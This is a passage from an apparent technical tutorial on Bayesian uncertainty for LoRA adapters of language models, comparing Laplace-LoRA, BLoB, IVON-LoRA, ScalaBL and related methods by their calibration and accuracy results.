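At x = 1, the probability moves only from 0.776 to about 0.76. At x = 4, it moves from 0.993 to about 0.94, so the predicted chance of a negative answer rises from 0.7% to 6%. Uncertainty about the slope matters much more far from the observations, because x multiplies any error in w. Temperature scaling cannot reproduce this effect, because it divides every logit by the same number. Dividing by 1.07 would make the same change at x = 1 but leave the probability at 0.99 at x = 4.

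As x grows, the point estimate's probability approaches 1, while the probit approximation levels off at about 0.96 rather than falling toward 0.5. This is because the Gaussian puts only 2% of its probability on negative slopes, and all the positive slopes give the same answer. A Laplace posterior can therefore make a model less confident about unfamiliar inputs while still leaving it fairly sure of its answers. In an adapter, the gradient of the logits with respect to the weights takes the place of x, and an unfamiliar input is one whose gradient points in directions that few training questions covered.

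### Compressing the curvature

For a whole adapter, F is still a 6-million-by-6-million matrix. Laplace-LoRA drops the correlations between adapter matrices, including those between A and B, and treats each matrix as a separate linear layer. It then compresses each layer's block of F with KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

Suppose a layer receives an input vector a, and the answer's log-probability has gradient u with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weight matrix is then uaᵀ, and the contribution to F is (aaᵀ) ⊗ (uuᵀ). The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. KFAC replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

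F_layer ≈ N × E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[uuᵀ]

This would be exact if aaᵀ and uuᵀ were uncorrelated, but in practice they are somewhat correlated. The approximation is even rougher for text, because a sentence's gradient is a sum of such products over its many tokens.

The matrix A of a rank-8 adapter maps 4,096 inputs to eight outputs, so its two factors are 4,096 × 4,096 and 8 × 8. Together they have about 16.8 million entries, instead of 1.07 billion. B's factors are the same sizes, but its large one comes from the output gradients. Each large factor is still as big as the full weight matrix that LoRA is meant to avoid training. Across the 128 adapter matrices on the queries and values of Llama 2 7B, the large factors would take up about 8.6 gigabytes.

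Yang and colleagues therefore store only a thin matrix C, with 4,096 rows and ten columns, such that CCᵀ approximates the large factor. They build it up without ever forming the large matrix:

1. Start with C full of zeros.
2. Attach the next input vector (or gradient vector, for B) as an eleventh column.
3. Compute a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of the eleven columns and how strong each one is.
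4. Keep the ten strongest directions, scaled by their strength, as the new C, and return to step 2.

Each large factor then needs 40,960 numbers. Prediction requires the inverse of F + λI, which is also cheap. If the small factor is LLᵀ and U = L ⊗ C, then

Σ = λ⁻¹I − λ⁻²U(I + λ⁻¹UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

and the only matrix to invert is 80 × 80.

The compression makes the approximation less accurate. Each adapter matrix has 32,768 weights, but U has only 80 columns, so the data can narrow the posterior in at most 80 directions. In every other direction, the variance stays at the prior's value, 1/λ. A direction that appears faintly in every training question may never make the top ten, so the algorithm would discard it each time. These errors all make the posterior wider than it would be with KFAC alone, which is another reason to choose λ carefully.

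### Setting the prior precision

One way to choose λ is to maximise the model evidence, for which the Laplace approximation gives a formula:

ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D | θ*) − (λ/2)‖θ*‖² + (P/2) ln λ − ½ ln det(F + λI)

where P is the number of adapter weights. The second term favours a small λ, since a strong prior makes the trained weights improbable. The last two terms together favour a large λ, since they penalise a prior much wider than the posterior. With the weights fixed, the two forces balance where

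λ‖θ*‖² = Σᵢ fᵢ/(fᵢ + λ)

and the fᵢ are the eigenvalues of F, its curvatures along its main directions. Each term on the right is near 1 for a direction that the data determine well and near 0 for one they do not, so the sum roughly counts the well-determined directions. In the one-weight example, if w is fitted again for each λ, the approximate evidence rises from 0.0064 at λ = 1 to a peak of 0.0099 near λ = 0.2. The evidence would therefore favour a weaker prior than the example assumed.

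Maximising the evidence takes 100 gradient steps in Yang's version and needs no extra data. But if the model is so confident on its training questions that all the fᵢ are tiny, the balancing λ will also be tiny, and the posterior can become far too wide. This may be why Laplace-LoRA seemed to make Mistral 7B underconfident on the ARC questions.

The other way is to tune λ on held-out questions. Yang and colleagues compute the logits and their gradients for those questions once, then adjust λ over 1,000 small steps to lower the NLL. This optimizes prediction quality directly, so it can partly compensate for errors in the curvature. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) write in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that tuning on predictions often works better, while using the evidence takes less computation.

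Kuśmierczyk and colleagues have since proposed a third way, which sets λ before fine-tuning starts. They run the pretrained model on the training questions and record each residual, the label minus the predicted probability. They then treat fine-tuning as a single random change to the weights that all the questions share. Two questions with similar gradients should then have residuals that tend to agree:

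E[rₙrₘ] ≈ v × (gₙ · gₘ)

Here r is a residual, g is the gradient of the prediction for that question, and v is the variance of one entry of the weight change. Fitting v by least squares over all pairs of questions gives a prior precision of α/√(vr), where α is LoRA's scaling constant and r is now the adapter's rank. The calculation takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for the fine-tuning.

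They tested the estimate on RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, using four text classification tasks and between 64 and 4,096 examples. It gave a lower NLL than the point estimate in all 46 runs, and than the evidence in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Searching for λ on held-out data lowered the NLL by a further 0.03 to 0.09. With 256 or more examples, also fitting a temperature on the held-out data removed most of that difference.

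Their theory implies that the best λ should fall with the square root of the rank, but in their experiments it fell almost in proportion to the rank. They trace this to linearised prediction, in which the variance depends on λ differently than it does under the prior. A precision tuned at rank 8 may therefore be far from the best value at rank 64.

### From uncertain weights to probabilities

The obvious way to use the posterior is to draw adapter weights from it and run the model with each draw. Laplace-LoRA does something cruder that works much better. It replaces the model by its first-order expansion around the trained weights,

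f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

where f(x, θ) is the vector of logits and J(x) holds their gradients with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is itself Gaussian, so the logits have mean f(x, θ*) and covariance

Λ = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

For a question with four options, Λ is a 4 × 4 matrix. The method draws sets of logits from this Gaussian, turns each set into probabilities with a softmax, and averages the probabilities. Drawing them takes little compute because the network does not run again. The Gaussian is centered on the trained model's logits, so the chosen answer seldom changes and accuracy stays about the same.

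Yang and colleagues compared this sampling with shortcuts that avoid it, including a version of the probit formula for several options. Sampling with the full matrix Λ had the highest accuracy throughout and an NLL among the best. The shortcuts were sometimes clearly worse, probably because they use only the variance of each logit and ignore the covariances. If a draw raises all four logits by 2, the probabilities don't change, so this shared variation should not lower the model's confidence. A formula that uses only the variances treats it the same as variation that changes the answer.

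Computing J(x) requires passing gradients backwards through the model for every new question, which *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a limitation where computing resources are scarce. Multiple-choice questions have a handful of logits, but a model writing text has one for every token in its vocabulary. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* that storing the gradients of all these logits can be prohibitive.

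### Training that stopped away from an optimum

The derivation assumed that θ* maximises the log posterior, but in practice it almost never does. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with zero weight decay, which left the prior out of training, so even at convergence they would have found the maximum-likelihood weights rather than the posterior maximum. Choosing λ afterwards changes the width of the posterior but not its centre.

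In the one-weight example, the maximum-likelihood weight is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, well above the 1.24 that the prior and the data imply together. A Laplace approximation centred at 2.20 has a variance of 1/(0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.53. It is wider than one centred at 1.24, but not by enough to make up for the misplaced centre, so its probability at x = 1 is 0.88 instead of 0.76.

Weber and colleagues point out that the linearised approach has a valid covariance at any weights, provided the prior is proper, such as a Gaussian. That is convenient, since true optima are hard to reach, but it also means that F + λI will produce a posterior around a half-trained model without any warning. Negative variances would at least reveal the problem with the exact Hessian, whereas the usual symptom with the Fisher matrix is a result that depends on when training stopped.

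Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, found such a dependence in a compressed form of Laplace-LoRA on Llama 2 7B. Starting from a better-chosen checkpoint of the same training run cut the ECE from 6.0 points to 4.3 on OpenBookQA and from 6.6 to 5.5 on ARC-Easy. If held-out data are available, it is therefore worth fitting the approximation at several checkpoints and comparing the results on those data.

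### Diagonal curvature

A much simpler way to compress F is to keep only its diagonal, one curvature per weight. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the six question sets that Yang's group used and compared the two approximations over five runs.

| | Point estimate | Laplace with KFAC | Laplace with diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, average (points) | 18.7 | 8.2 | 19.9 |
| ECE, ARC-Easy | 10.5 | 15.1 | 34.5 |
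| Accuracy, average (%) | 79.5 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 72.5 | 71.5 | 61.8 |
| NLL, average | 1.74 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The diagonal version had a slightly worse average ECE than the point estimate but a far lower NLL, which suggests that it turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one. If so, its 80.5% accuracy and ECE of 34.5 on ARC-Easy would put its average confidence there near 46%. Even KFAC worsened the ECE on ARC-Easy, probably for the same reason.

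The diagonal approximation overestimates the output variance because it ignores correlations between weights. Suppose that k weights affect the output only through their sum, and that the training data determine the sum with a variance of 1/c. The individual weights can vary widely as long as they compensate for one another. A diagonal approximation gives each weight an independent variance of about 1/c, so the variance of the sum becomes k/c, which is k times too large. KFAC avoids most of this error because it keeps the correlations within each layer.

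Part of the poor performance comes from how λ is chosen. When Yang and colleagues used diagonal curvature on Llama 2 7B and chose λ using the evidence, accuracy fell on both ARC sets and the ECE was higher than the point estimate's on three of the six sets. Results were much better when they tuned λ on held-out data. The evidence is therefore not a reliable way to choose λ with a diagonal approximation. An ECE that rises while the NLL falls is a sign that the posterior is too wide.

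### Too few examples

A weight posterior should help most on small datasets, but these also provide the least information about curvature. Each question with two answer options adds one direction to F, so after 64 such questions F has curvature in at most 64 of the adapter's hundreds of thousands or millions of directions. KFAC spreads this curvature to combinations of inputs and output gradients that never occurred together in any example, because it approximates F with a product of two averages.

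Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this situation with 64 examples, 51 for training and 13 for validation. Laplace with the evidence did no better on NLL than the pretrained model without fine-tuning. Fitting a temperature on the validation set raised both the NLL and the ECE of every method. Laplace with their own estimate of λ did improve on the pretrained model, perhaps because that estimate relies on the pretrained model's residuals rather than on the curvature around weights fitted to 51 examples.

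Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one is thus a useful check that takes little compute. If the fine-tuned model with its posterior has a higher NLL than the pretrained model, the dataset was too small to fine-tune the model or to estimate the curvature, and widening the posterior will not fix that.

### Why drawing the weights fails

It seems odd that a linear approximation of the network should give better predictions than the network itself. The adapter's symmetry is the simplest way to see why it does. For any invertible 8 × 8 matrix R,

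BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so multiplying B by R and A by its inverse changes the weights without changing the model. Each adapter has a 64-dimensional family of weight settings that all behave identically. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) uses this to show that the eight components of an adapter have no identity of their own, and that a posterior with one variance per weight can't preserve the symmetry.

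The smallest possible adapter is a product of two numbers, b and a. Suppose training ended at b = a = 1 and plentiful data have fixed the product at 1. The settings that fit the data lie on the curve ba = 1. At the point (1, 1), the loss is flat along the tangent to this curve, where b rises as much as a falls, so a Laplace approximation with the full curvature gives that direction the prior's variance, 1/λ. But draws along the tangent leave the curve, because the curve bends. A draw at b = 1 + t and a = 1 − t has the product 1 − t², an error of t². With λ = 1, a draw two standard deviations out has a product of −1, and the average product over all draws is 0.5. More data would not reduce this error, because the loss stays flat in that direction.

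Linearised prediction replaces ba with b + a − 1, which equals 1 everywhere along the tangent, so the same draws now all give the right product. The quadratic approximation behind the Gaussian assumes that moving along the flat direction does not change the loss, and linearising the network ensures that it does not change the predictions either.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, prove a general version of this argument. When a network has far more weights than training examples, small steps in many directions in weight space leave all its training predictions unchanged. With 640 two-option questions and 6 million adapter weights, this is true of more than 99.9% of directions, and the posterior keeps the prior's full variance in all of them. Steps of that size don't change a linearised network's predictions on the training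 questions, but they do change the real network's, so weights drawn from the posterior no longer fit the training data.

In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 44,000 weights classified 92.6% of test images correctly with linearised prediction and 14.6% when they drew the weights, at the same prior precision. Guessing would score about 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, linearising reached 86.3%. Drawing weights reached 71.7%, but only because they had chosen a high prior precision, which also removes most of the uncertainty. Weber and colleagues compared the two methods by fitting a small network to a noisy sine curve. With the full curvature matrix, drawing weights had a higher (worse) NLL than linearising under all four ways of tuning they tried. With a diagonal matrix, neither was consistently better.

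A correct Laplace approximation should hardly change the accuracy. If accuracy collapses when predictions use the posterior, the likely causes are sampling weights from the posterior or setting λ much too small.

Laplace-LoRA differs from the two-number example in that it drops the correlations between A and B, so its posterior has no flat direction along the tangent. It constrains b and a separately, which doubles the variance of the linearised product. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) includes the parts of the KFAC matrix that connect A with B, which should reduce this error. The flat directions that come from having few examples remain in either case.

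Even after linearising, the amount of uncertainty depends on which of many equivalent settings the optimiser happened to reach. Where the data provide no curvature, the linearised product has a variance of (a² + b²)/λ. This is 2/λ at a = b = 1 but about 100/λ at a = 0.1 and b = 10, even though both settings give the same model. Roy and colleagues note that this dependence can make Laplace approximations unstable.

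Roy and colleagues propose replacing the single Gaussian draw with a random walk that recomputes the curvature after each small step and moves only in directions that change the predictions. The method needs no linearisation, and it reached 98.7% on MNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10. But it takes several times as long as an ordinary draw, and the theory requires the full curvature matrix. They say it is unclear whether the method would suit diagonal or block-diagonal approximations, which are the only practical ones for a large adapter.

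### Smaller subspaces and current software

Another way to deal with the symmetry is to remove it. Dubovik and colleagues write the update as

W = W₀ + BRA

where R is a small square matrix and only R is uncertain. Once B and A are fixed, no other R gives the same update, so the freedom to trade B against A is gone. At rank 8, R has 64 entries and its KFAC factors are both 8 × 8, so the method also has no need for the low-rank compression. Other flat directions can still exist, but there are far fewer of them.

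The choice of B and A matters a lot. Dubovik and colleagues took them from the strongest directions of the pretrained weight matrix, and compared this with a version that also accounts for typical inputs, a basis of cosine waves, and random directions. The first two performed best, with similar results. Random directions did much worse, especially at low rank. KFAC was only slightly better than a diagonal approximation in this comparison.

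On Llama 2 7B they also trained B, R and A together and then made only R uncertain. The resulting posterior was about as well calibrated as ordinary Laplace-LoRA's, but took about 16,000 numbers instead of 5.6 million. Its ECE was 6.5 points on OpenBookQA (6.4 for Laplace-LoRA), 4.6 on ARC-Easy (5.4) and 6.4 on ARC-Challenge (7.4). The comparison is not entirely fair, because they copied the Laplace-LoRA figures from Yang's paper and adapted more of the model's weight matrices themselves, which probably explains their higher accuracy. Fixing B and A from the start saves more, but at rank 32 it reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 53.6%, compared with 65.3% for Laplace-LoRA.

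The curvature can be calculated without fine-tuning an adapter first. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same Fisher and KFAC approximations at a fixed checkpoint of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of generating text strictly from left to right.

Yang and colleagues have released two implementations of Laplace-LoRA. The original builds on Laplace Redux, a general PyTorch library for Laplace approximations, and the newer one is a standalone package that they planned to keep supporting. For JAX, Google's numerical computing framework, Weber and colleagues wrote laplax, which lets users change the curvature approximation, the method for tuning λ and the prediction step independently. When it was released in 2025, laplax offered full, diagonal and low-rank curvature but no general KFAC, so anyone using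 it for Laplace-LoRA had to add KFAC themselves.

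## Learning the uncertainty during fine-tuning with variational methods

Laplace-LoRA can measure curvature only at the weights that ordinary fine-tuning produced, and if the model is already overconfident, there is little curvature left to measure. A variational method instead adjusts the mean and spread of every uncertain weight from the first training step. The mean can then settle where moderate changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, even if the training loss is lower elsewhere.

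### The variational objective

The first step is to choose a family of simple distributions q(θ), usually Gaussians with an independent spread for each weight. The aim is to find the member of the family closest to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL[q ‖ p] = E_q[ln q(θ) − ln p(θ)], where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

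KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)] = ln p(D) − (E_q[ln p(D | θ)] − KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)])

Since ln p(D) does not depend on q, maximising the expression in brackets brings q as close to the posterior as its family allows. This expression is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it never exceeds ln p(D). Its expected log-likelihood favours a narrow distribution around weights that fit the training answers, while the divergence from the prior favours a wide one.

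The earlier example with one weight, ten observations and a prior precision of 1 shows how the result differs from a Laplace approximation. The best Gaussian, with mean m and variance s², satisfies

m = 9 − 10 E_q[sigmoid(w)]

1/s² = 1 + 10 E_q[sigmoid(w)(1 − sigmoid(w))]

These are the Laplace equations with averages over the Gaussian instead of values at its peak. The solution is m ≈ 1.30 and s² ≈ 0.37, close to the Laplace values of 1.24 and 0.365. The difference is greater for an overconfident model. At a logit of 7, the curvature factor p(1 − p) is only about 0.001. If some draws fall to a logit of 2, where the factor is 0.105, they raise its average substantially.

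### Gradients through random weights

To train m and s, gradient descent needs the slope of an average over random weights. The reparameterisation trick is to write each weight as

θ = m + s × ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

The distribution of ε is fixed, so ordinary backpropagation can compute gradients for the mean m and the spread s. If g is the gradient of the loss at the drawn weight, the gradient is g for m and g × ε for s. One draw per training step gives a noisy gradient estimate that is right on average.

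The average of g × ε equals s times the average curvature of the loss. The spread therefore shrinks in proportion to this curvature, while the divergence pushes it back towards the prior's spread. Bayes by Backprop, a 2015 method, trains whole networks this way.

### BLoB: a random A and an ordinary B

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied Bayes by Backprop to LoRA, with several changes to make it work in a short fine-tuning run. Each entry of the adapter matrix A has its own Gaussian, with mean Mᵢⱼ and standard deviation Ωᵢⱼ. The matrix B is trained without a distribution.

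They left B out because LoRA starts it at zero. If B had a spread, BA would still average zero at the start, but every draw would disturb every adapted layer. When Wang and colleagues gave both matrices the same initial spread and prior, training failed on all six question sets. Reducing B's spread a hundredfold fixed the failure, but the NLL was still higher on every set than with a random A alone (0.80 against 0.63 on Winogrande-small). Keeping B deterministic also makes BA linear in the random weights. In the earlier two-number example, the draws were wrong because the curve ba = 1 bends, and that error disappears if only a varies.

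Independent noise on A implies structured noise on the full weight matrix W. Its mean is W₀ + BM, and column j has the covariance

Cov(column j) = B diag(Ω₁ⱼ², …, Ωᵣⱼ²) Bᵀ

with no correlation between columns. In a matrix of width 4,096 with a rank-8 adapter, the noise in each column's 4,096 entries comes from just eight random numbers, so the entries are strongly correlated. It also means that the layer's output can vary in only eight directions, the ones that the columns of B span. The method treats the other 4,088 as certain.

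Since the prior and q are both Gaussian, their divergence has an exact formula. Leaving out constants, it is

KL = (1/2σₚ²) Σᵢⱼ (Mᵢⱼ² + Ωᵢⱼ²) − Σᵢⱼ ln Ωᵢⱼ

where σₚ is the prior's standard deviation, 0.2 in the main experiments. The first sum penalises large means and spreads, and the logarithm penalises spreads near zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that this equals the divergence over the full matrix W, provided the prior on each column of W has covariance σₚ²BBᵀ. But training changes B, so it also changes the prior on W. If B doubles while M and Ω halve, the distribution over W stays the same but the penalty changes, which would not happen if the prior on W were fixed.

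### Widening the spread in 5,000 steps

BLoB's spreads start between 0.00125 and 0.0025, about a hundredth of the prior's, so that the early noise does little damage. They have only 5,000 steps to grow. Bayes by Backprop keeps each spread positive by writing it as ln(1 + eᵖ) and training p. When the spread is small, the divergence widens it very slowly, by about the learning rate times the spread at each step.

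BLoB instead sets Ω = G² and trains G. At each step, the divergence now widens a small spread by about four times the learning rate, regardless of how small the spread is. At a spread of 0.01, this is 400 times faster than in the older version. Wang and colleagues tested both versions with the data term removed, starting from a spread of 0.01 with a prior of width 1. The squared version needed about 5,000 steps and the older one nearly 100,000. They also use plain gradient descent for the divergence and AdamW, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, for the data term. AdamW rescales gradients to similar sizes, so using it for the divergence would probably have cancelled much of the speed-up.

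A further change, flipout, reduces noise in the gradients. Examples in the same batch normally share one draw of the weights, so an unlucky draw affects them all. Flipout multiplies the noise in the weights by random plus and minus signs, chosen separately for each example. The flipped noise has the same distribution because a Gaussian is symmetric, and its effects partly cancel across the batch. Flipout may not be essential, since *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* reports no noticeable benefit from it in a related method.

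The full training loop is short:

1. Set M as LoRA would set A, set B to zero, and choose small random values for G.
2. Take a batch of four examples, draw one noise matrix E, and flip its signs for each example.
3. Run the model with A = M + G² ∘ E, where ∘ multiplies entry by entry.
4. Compute the loss on the correct answers and add the weighted divergence.
5. Update M, G and B, and return to step 2.

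To make a prediction, BLoB takes the predictive average over several draws of A.

### Accuracy and calibration when sampling

A prediction can also use the means alone, which takes a single run of the model. Wang and colleagues compared this on Llama 2 7B with averaging predictions over five and ten draws. The results below are averages over the six question sets Yang and colleagues used.

| | Point estimate | BLoB, means only | BLoB, 5 draws | BLoB, 10 draws |
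|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Winogrande-small (%) | 69.0 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| ECE, Winogrande-small (points) | 29.8 | 20.6 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| NLL, Winogrande-small | 3.17 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy, average (%) | 77.7 | 78.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| ECE, average (points) | 18.1 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| NLL, average | 1.53 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Most of the fall in NLL comes from training with noise, since the means alone have less than half the point estimate's NLL. Sampling then more than halves the remaining ECE but loses some accuracy. Each draw gets some answers wrong that the means get right, and averaging over draws removes these errors only gradually. Accuracy was lower with five draws than with ten on five of the six datasets.

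The recovery in accuracy at ten draws is less certain than these early results suggest. Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, trained BLoB on four fifths of the same data. On Winogrande-small, using ten draws instead of the mean weights cut the ECE from 21.2 to 11.2 points, but accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.6%. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation* reports 64.9% accuracy with ten draws, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points over three runs. The improvement in calibration has been fairly consistent, but the loss of accuracy varies.

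### IVON-LoRA: a variance from the optimiser

BLoB stores an extra matrix of spreads and changes how the adapter runs. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, instead replaced the optimiser. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to scale the steps. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) scales them with a running estimate h of the loss's curvature, and the same number gives each weight's variance:

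v = 1/(λ(h + δ))

Here δ is the weight decay, and λ now means an effective number of training examples rather than the prior precision. The loss is an average over examples, so λh is the total curvature and λδ serves as the prior precision. In the one-weight example, λ = 10, h ≈ 0.167 and δ = 0.1, which gives 0.37 again.

At each step, IVON draws the weights from the current Gaussian and computes the gradient g. The average of g × ε is s times the curvature h, so g × ε / s is an estimate of h. A single estimate is very noisy, so the optimiser keeps a running average. This adds about 1% to the time of a training step.

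The formula for v is the same as for a diagonal Laplace approximation, which did badly on these question sets. On an exactly quadratic loss, the two methods would give identical variances, and both would ignore correlations between weights. But IVON measures curvature at noisy weights throughout training, and the means can move in response. Cong and colleagues say that why IVON succeeds is not fully understood. They hypothesize that variational training tends to find flat regions of the loss, which limits overfitting on small datasets.

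IVON-LoRA treats both A and B as random, so W is no longer Gaussian. Training still worked, but it needs care. The user must choose the initial variance as well as λ, and Cong and colleagues recommend setting the initial variance close to the final variance.

### Pruning the most uncertain weights

Cong and colleagues (2025) added a step after training that sets the 10% of weights with the highest variance in each adapter matrix to zero. High variance means low curvature, so the loss should hardly depend on these weights. Pruning them also removes the largest sources of noise in the sampled weights. In tests that pruned up to half of the weights, choosing by variance consistently gave better accuracy and likelihood than choosing at random. Pruning a small share clearly improved calibration with little effect on accuracy.

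The AdamW baseline was not pruned, so pruning may explain part of IVON-LoRA's advantage in the 2025 results. It can't explain all of it, because IVON-LoRA also beat AdamW in the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 7B, which did not use pruning. In those experiments, predicting from the means raised average accuracy from 76.1% to 78.9% and cut the ECE from 21.8 to 17.2 points.

With pruning, the two methods respond differently to sampling on Llama 3.2 3B. The results are averages over the six question sets and five runs, with ten draws where marked in the table.

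| | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| IVON-LoRA, means only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, 10 draws | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, means only | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |

Sampling barely lowers IVON-LoRA's accuracy, but it improves calibration less than it does for BLoB, which loses 1.7 points of accuracy and halves its ECE. This is probably because IVON-LoRA's draws stay closer to the means. Their spread was sometimes clearly too small. In the 2024 experiments on Winogrande-medium, ten draws gave an NLL of 2.16, slightly worse than AdamW's 2.03.

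### ScalaBL: eight random numbers per layer

BLoB needs a spread for every entry of A, so the number of spreads grows with the width of the model. ScalaBL, the method of *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation*, avoids this by writing the update as

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

where s is a vector with one entry per rank. Only s is random, with a Gaussian for each entry, while A and B are ordinary trained matrices. The idea comes from the singular value decomposition: ScalaBL treats a matrix's directions as known and their strengths as uncertain.

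At rank 8, each adapted layer needs eight means and eight spreads. For Qwen2.5 7B, this adds 912 parameters to the adapter, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB. The training loop is much like BLoB's. Each step draws s, runs the model, adds the divergence for s to the loss, and updates all trainable parameters by backpropagation.

The saving limits the kinds of uncertainty ScalaBL can express. Its update is a sum of eight fixed patterns, and each draw changes only their strengths. If an unfamiliar question produces features that A does not respond to, changing the strengths has no effect in that layer, whereas BLoB's noise in A would still reach the output. In principle, ScalaBL should therefore be worse than BLoB at recognising questions unlike its training data.

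The available tests do not show this weakness. With Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, ScalaBL had an ECE of 16.9 points on college chemistry and 16.3 on college physics, compared with 16.2 and 16.9 for BLoB. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so these tests could easily miss a moderate difference.

ScalaBL also scales better to higher ranks. As the rank rose from 4 to 32, BLoB lost accuracy on five of the six question sets, while ScalaBL gained slightly on most of them. BLoB probably lost accuracy because each extra row of A adds its own noise to every entry of W, so the total variance grows with the rank if the prior on A stays the same.

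With only eight random numbers per layer, ScalaBL can feasibly learn all the correlations between them. Learning them should allow a closer fit to the posterior, but it made calibration worse on five of the six datasets. On Winogrande-small, the ECE rose from 8.9 to 13.3 points and the NLL from 0.51 to 0.67. Perhaps training did not find the best full covariance. If it did, a closer approximation to the posterior gave worse probabilities, and ScalaBL's good calibration comes partly from the errors in its approximation.

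### Uncertainty that depends on the question

BLoB, IVON-LoRA and ScalaBL use the same distribution over the weights for every question. Rahmati and colleagues argue that this neglects aleatoric uncertainty, since some questions are inherently more ambiguous than others. Their method, C-LoRA, places a random 8 × 8 matrix E between B and A, and the distribution of E depends on the input. In each adapted layer, a small network takes the eight numbers that A produces for the current input and returns a mean and a spread for each of E's 64 entries. Each training example therefore has its own divergence term.

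The C-LoRA paper compares its method with a simpler version in which E's distribution does not depend on the input. With ten draws, the average ECE over the six question sets was 4.9 points for C-LoRA and 11.5 for the simpler version. But C-LoRA already had an average ECE of 6.3 when it used only the means, so most of the improvement came from letting the mean of E depend on the question rather than from the random draws.

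The distribution C-LoRA learns over E is also not a weight posterior in the usual sense. A posterior narrows with more training data, but the spread of E is specific to each input and need not shrink as the dataset grows. Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge that C-LoRA leaves out epistemic uncertainty, and suggest adding it with a distribution over A, B or the small network. It is unclear how much a random E helps represent aleatoric uncertainty, because a model's output probabilities can already express it.

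### More flexible distributions

Independent Gaussians cannot represent correlated or lopsided uncertainty in the adapter weights. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, address both limits with an idea from sparse Gaussian processes. They introduce a small random matrix U to summarise each of A and B. Given its U, an adapter matrix is Gaussian with mean

T_r U T_c

where T_r and T_c are learned matrices that expand U to the full size. Entries that depend on the same part of U vary together, so the method represents correlations without storing a large covariance matrix.

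The distribution of U can also be non-Gaussian. Lin and colleagues start with independent Gaussian noise and pass it through a normalising flow, a learned invertible function that can reshape the distribution. Because the function is invertible, they can calculate how it changes probability densities, which they need for the divergence. If all the randomness shrinks to zero, the method reduces to an ordinary LoRA update.

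They report reducing ECE by up to 84% and NLL by up to 76%, on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may come from label smoothing, which they use during training with a strength of 0.1. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others, so it discourages extreme confidence even in a point estimate.

### What tempering does to the posterior

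These methods often change the balance between data and prior that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the divergence has a weight β, so that training maximises E_q[ln p(D | θ)] − β KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)]. If q could take any shape, the best one would be

q(θ) ∝ p(D | θ)^(1/β) × p(θ)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Setting β to ½ counts every training example twice, which makes the distribution narrower. Researchers call a posterior with β below 1 cold. In IVON's notation, 1/β is λ/N, where N is the number of training examples, so a λ above N gives a cold posterior.

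In the one-weight example, counting each of the ten observations twice moves the Laplace mean from 1.24 to 1.54 and cuts the variance from 0.365 to 0.26. At x = 4, the predicted chance of a negative answer falls from 6% to about 2%, even though there is no new data.

The argument for tempering is that Bayes' rule gives a reliable posterior only if the likelihood is accurate. Cong and colleagues target a generalised posterior, which combines a prior with a loss function that need not be a true model of how the data arose, so the weight given to the loss is a choice. Laurence Aitchison, who co-wrote the Laplace-LoRA paper, argued in 2020 that curated datasets justify a cold posterior. Such datasets tend to contain examples on which the annotators agreed, so each label is more reliable than the usual likelihood assumes.

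This defence is reasonable when β is constant, because the result is then an exact posterior for a modified likelihood, or an approximation to one. But it does not determine β. Cong and colleagues suggest using the smallest λ that keeps training stable, which depends on the optimiser rather than on how reliable the labels are. The posterior's spread then no longer measures how much uncertainty the data leave. When β is below 1, the objective can also exceed ln p(D), so it is no longer a lower bound and is unsafe for choosing between priors.

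BLoB is harder to defend on these grounds, because its β changes constantly. The weight on the divergence doubles from one batch to the next within a cycle, so the model fits the data first and widens its spreads later. The length of a cycle depends on an adjusted dataset size,

L* = 100 × L^(π/8)

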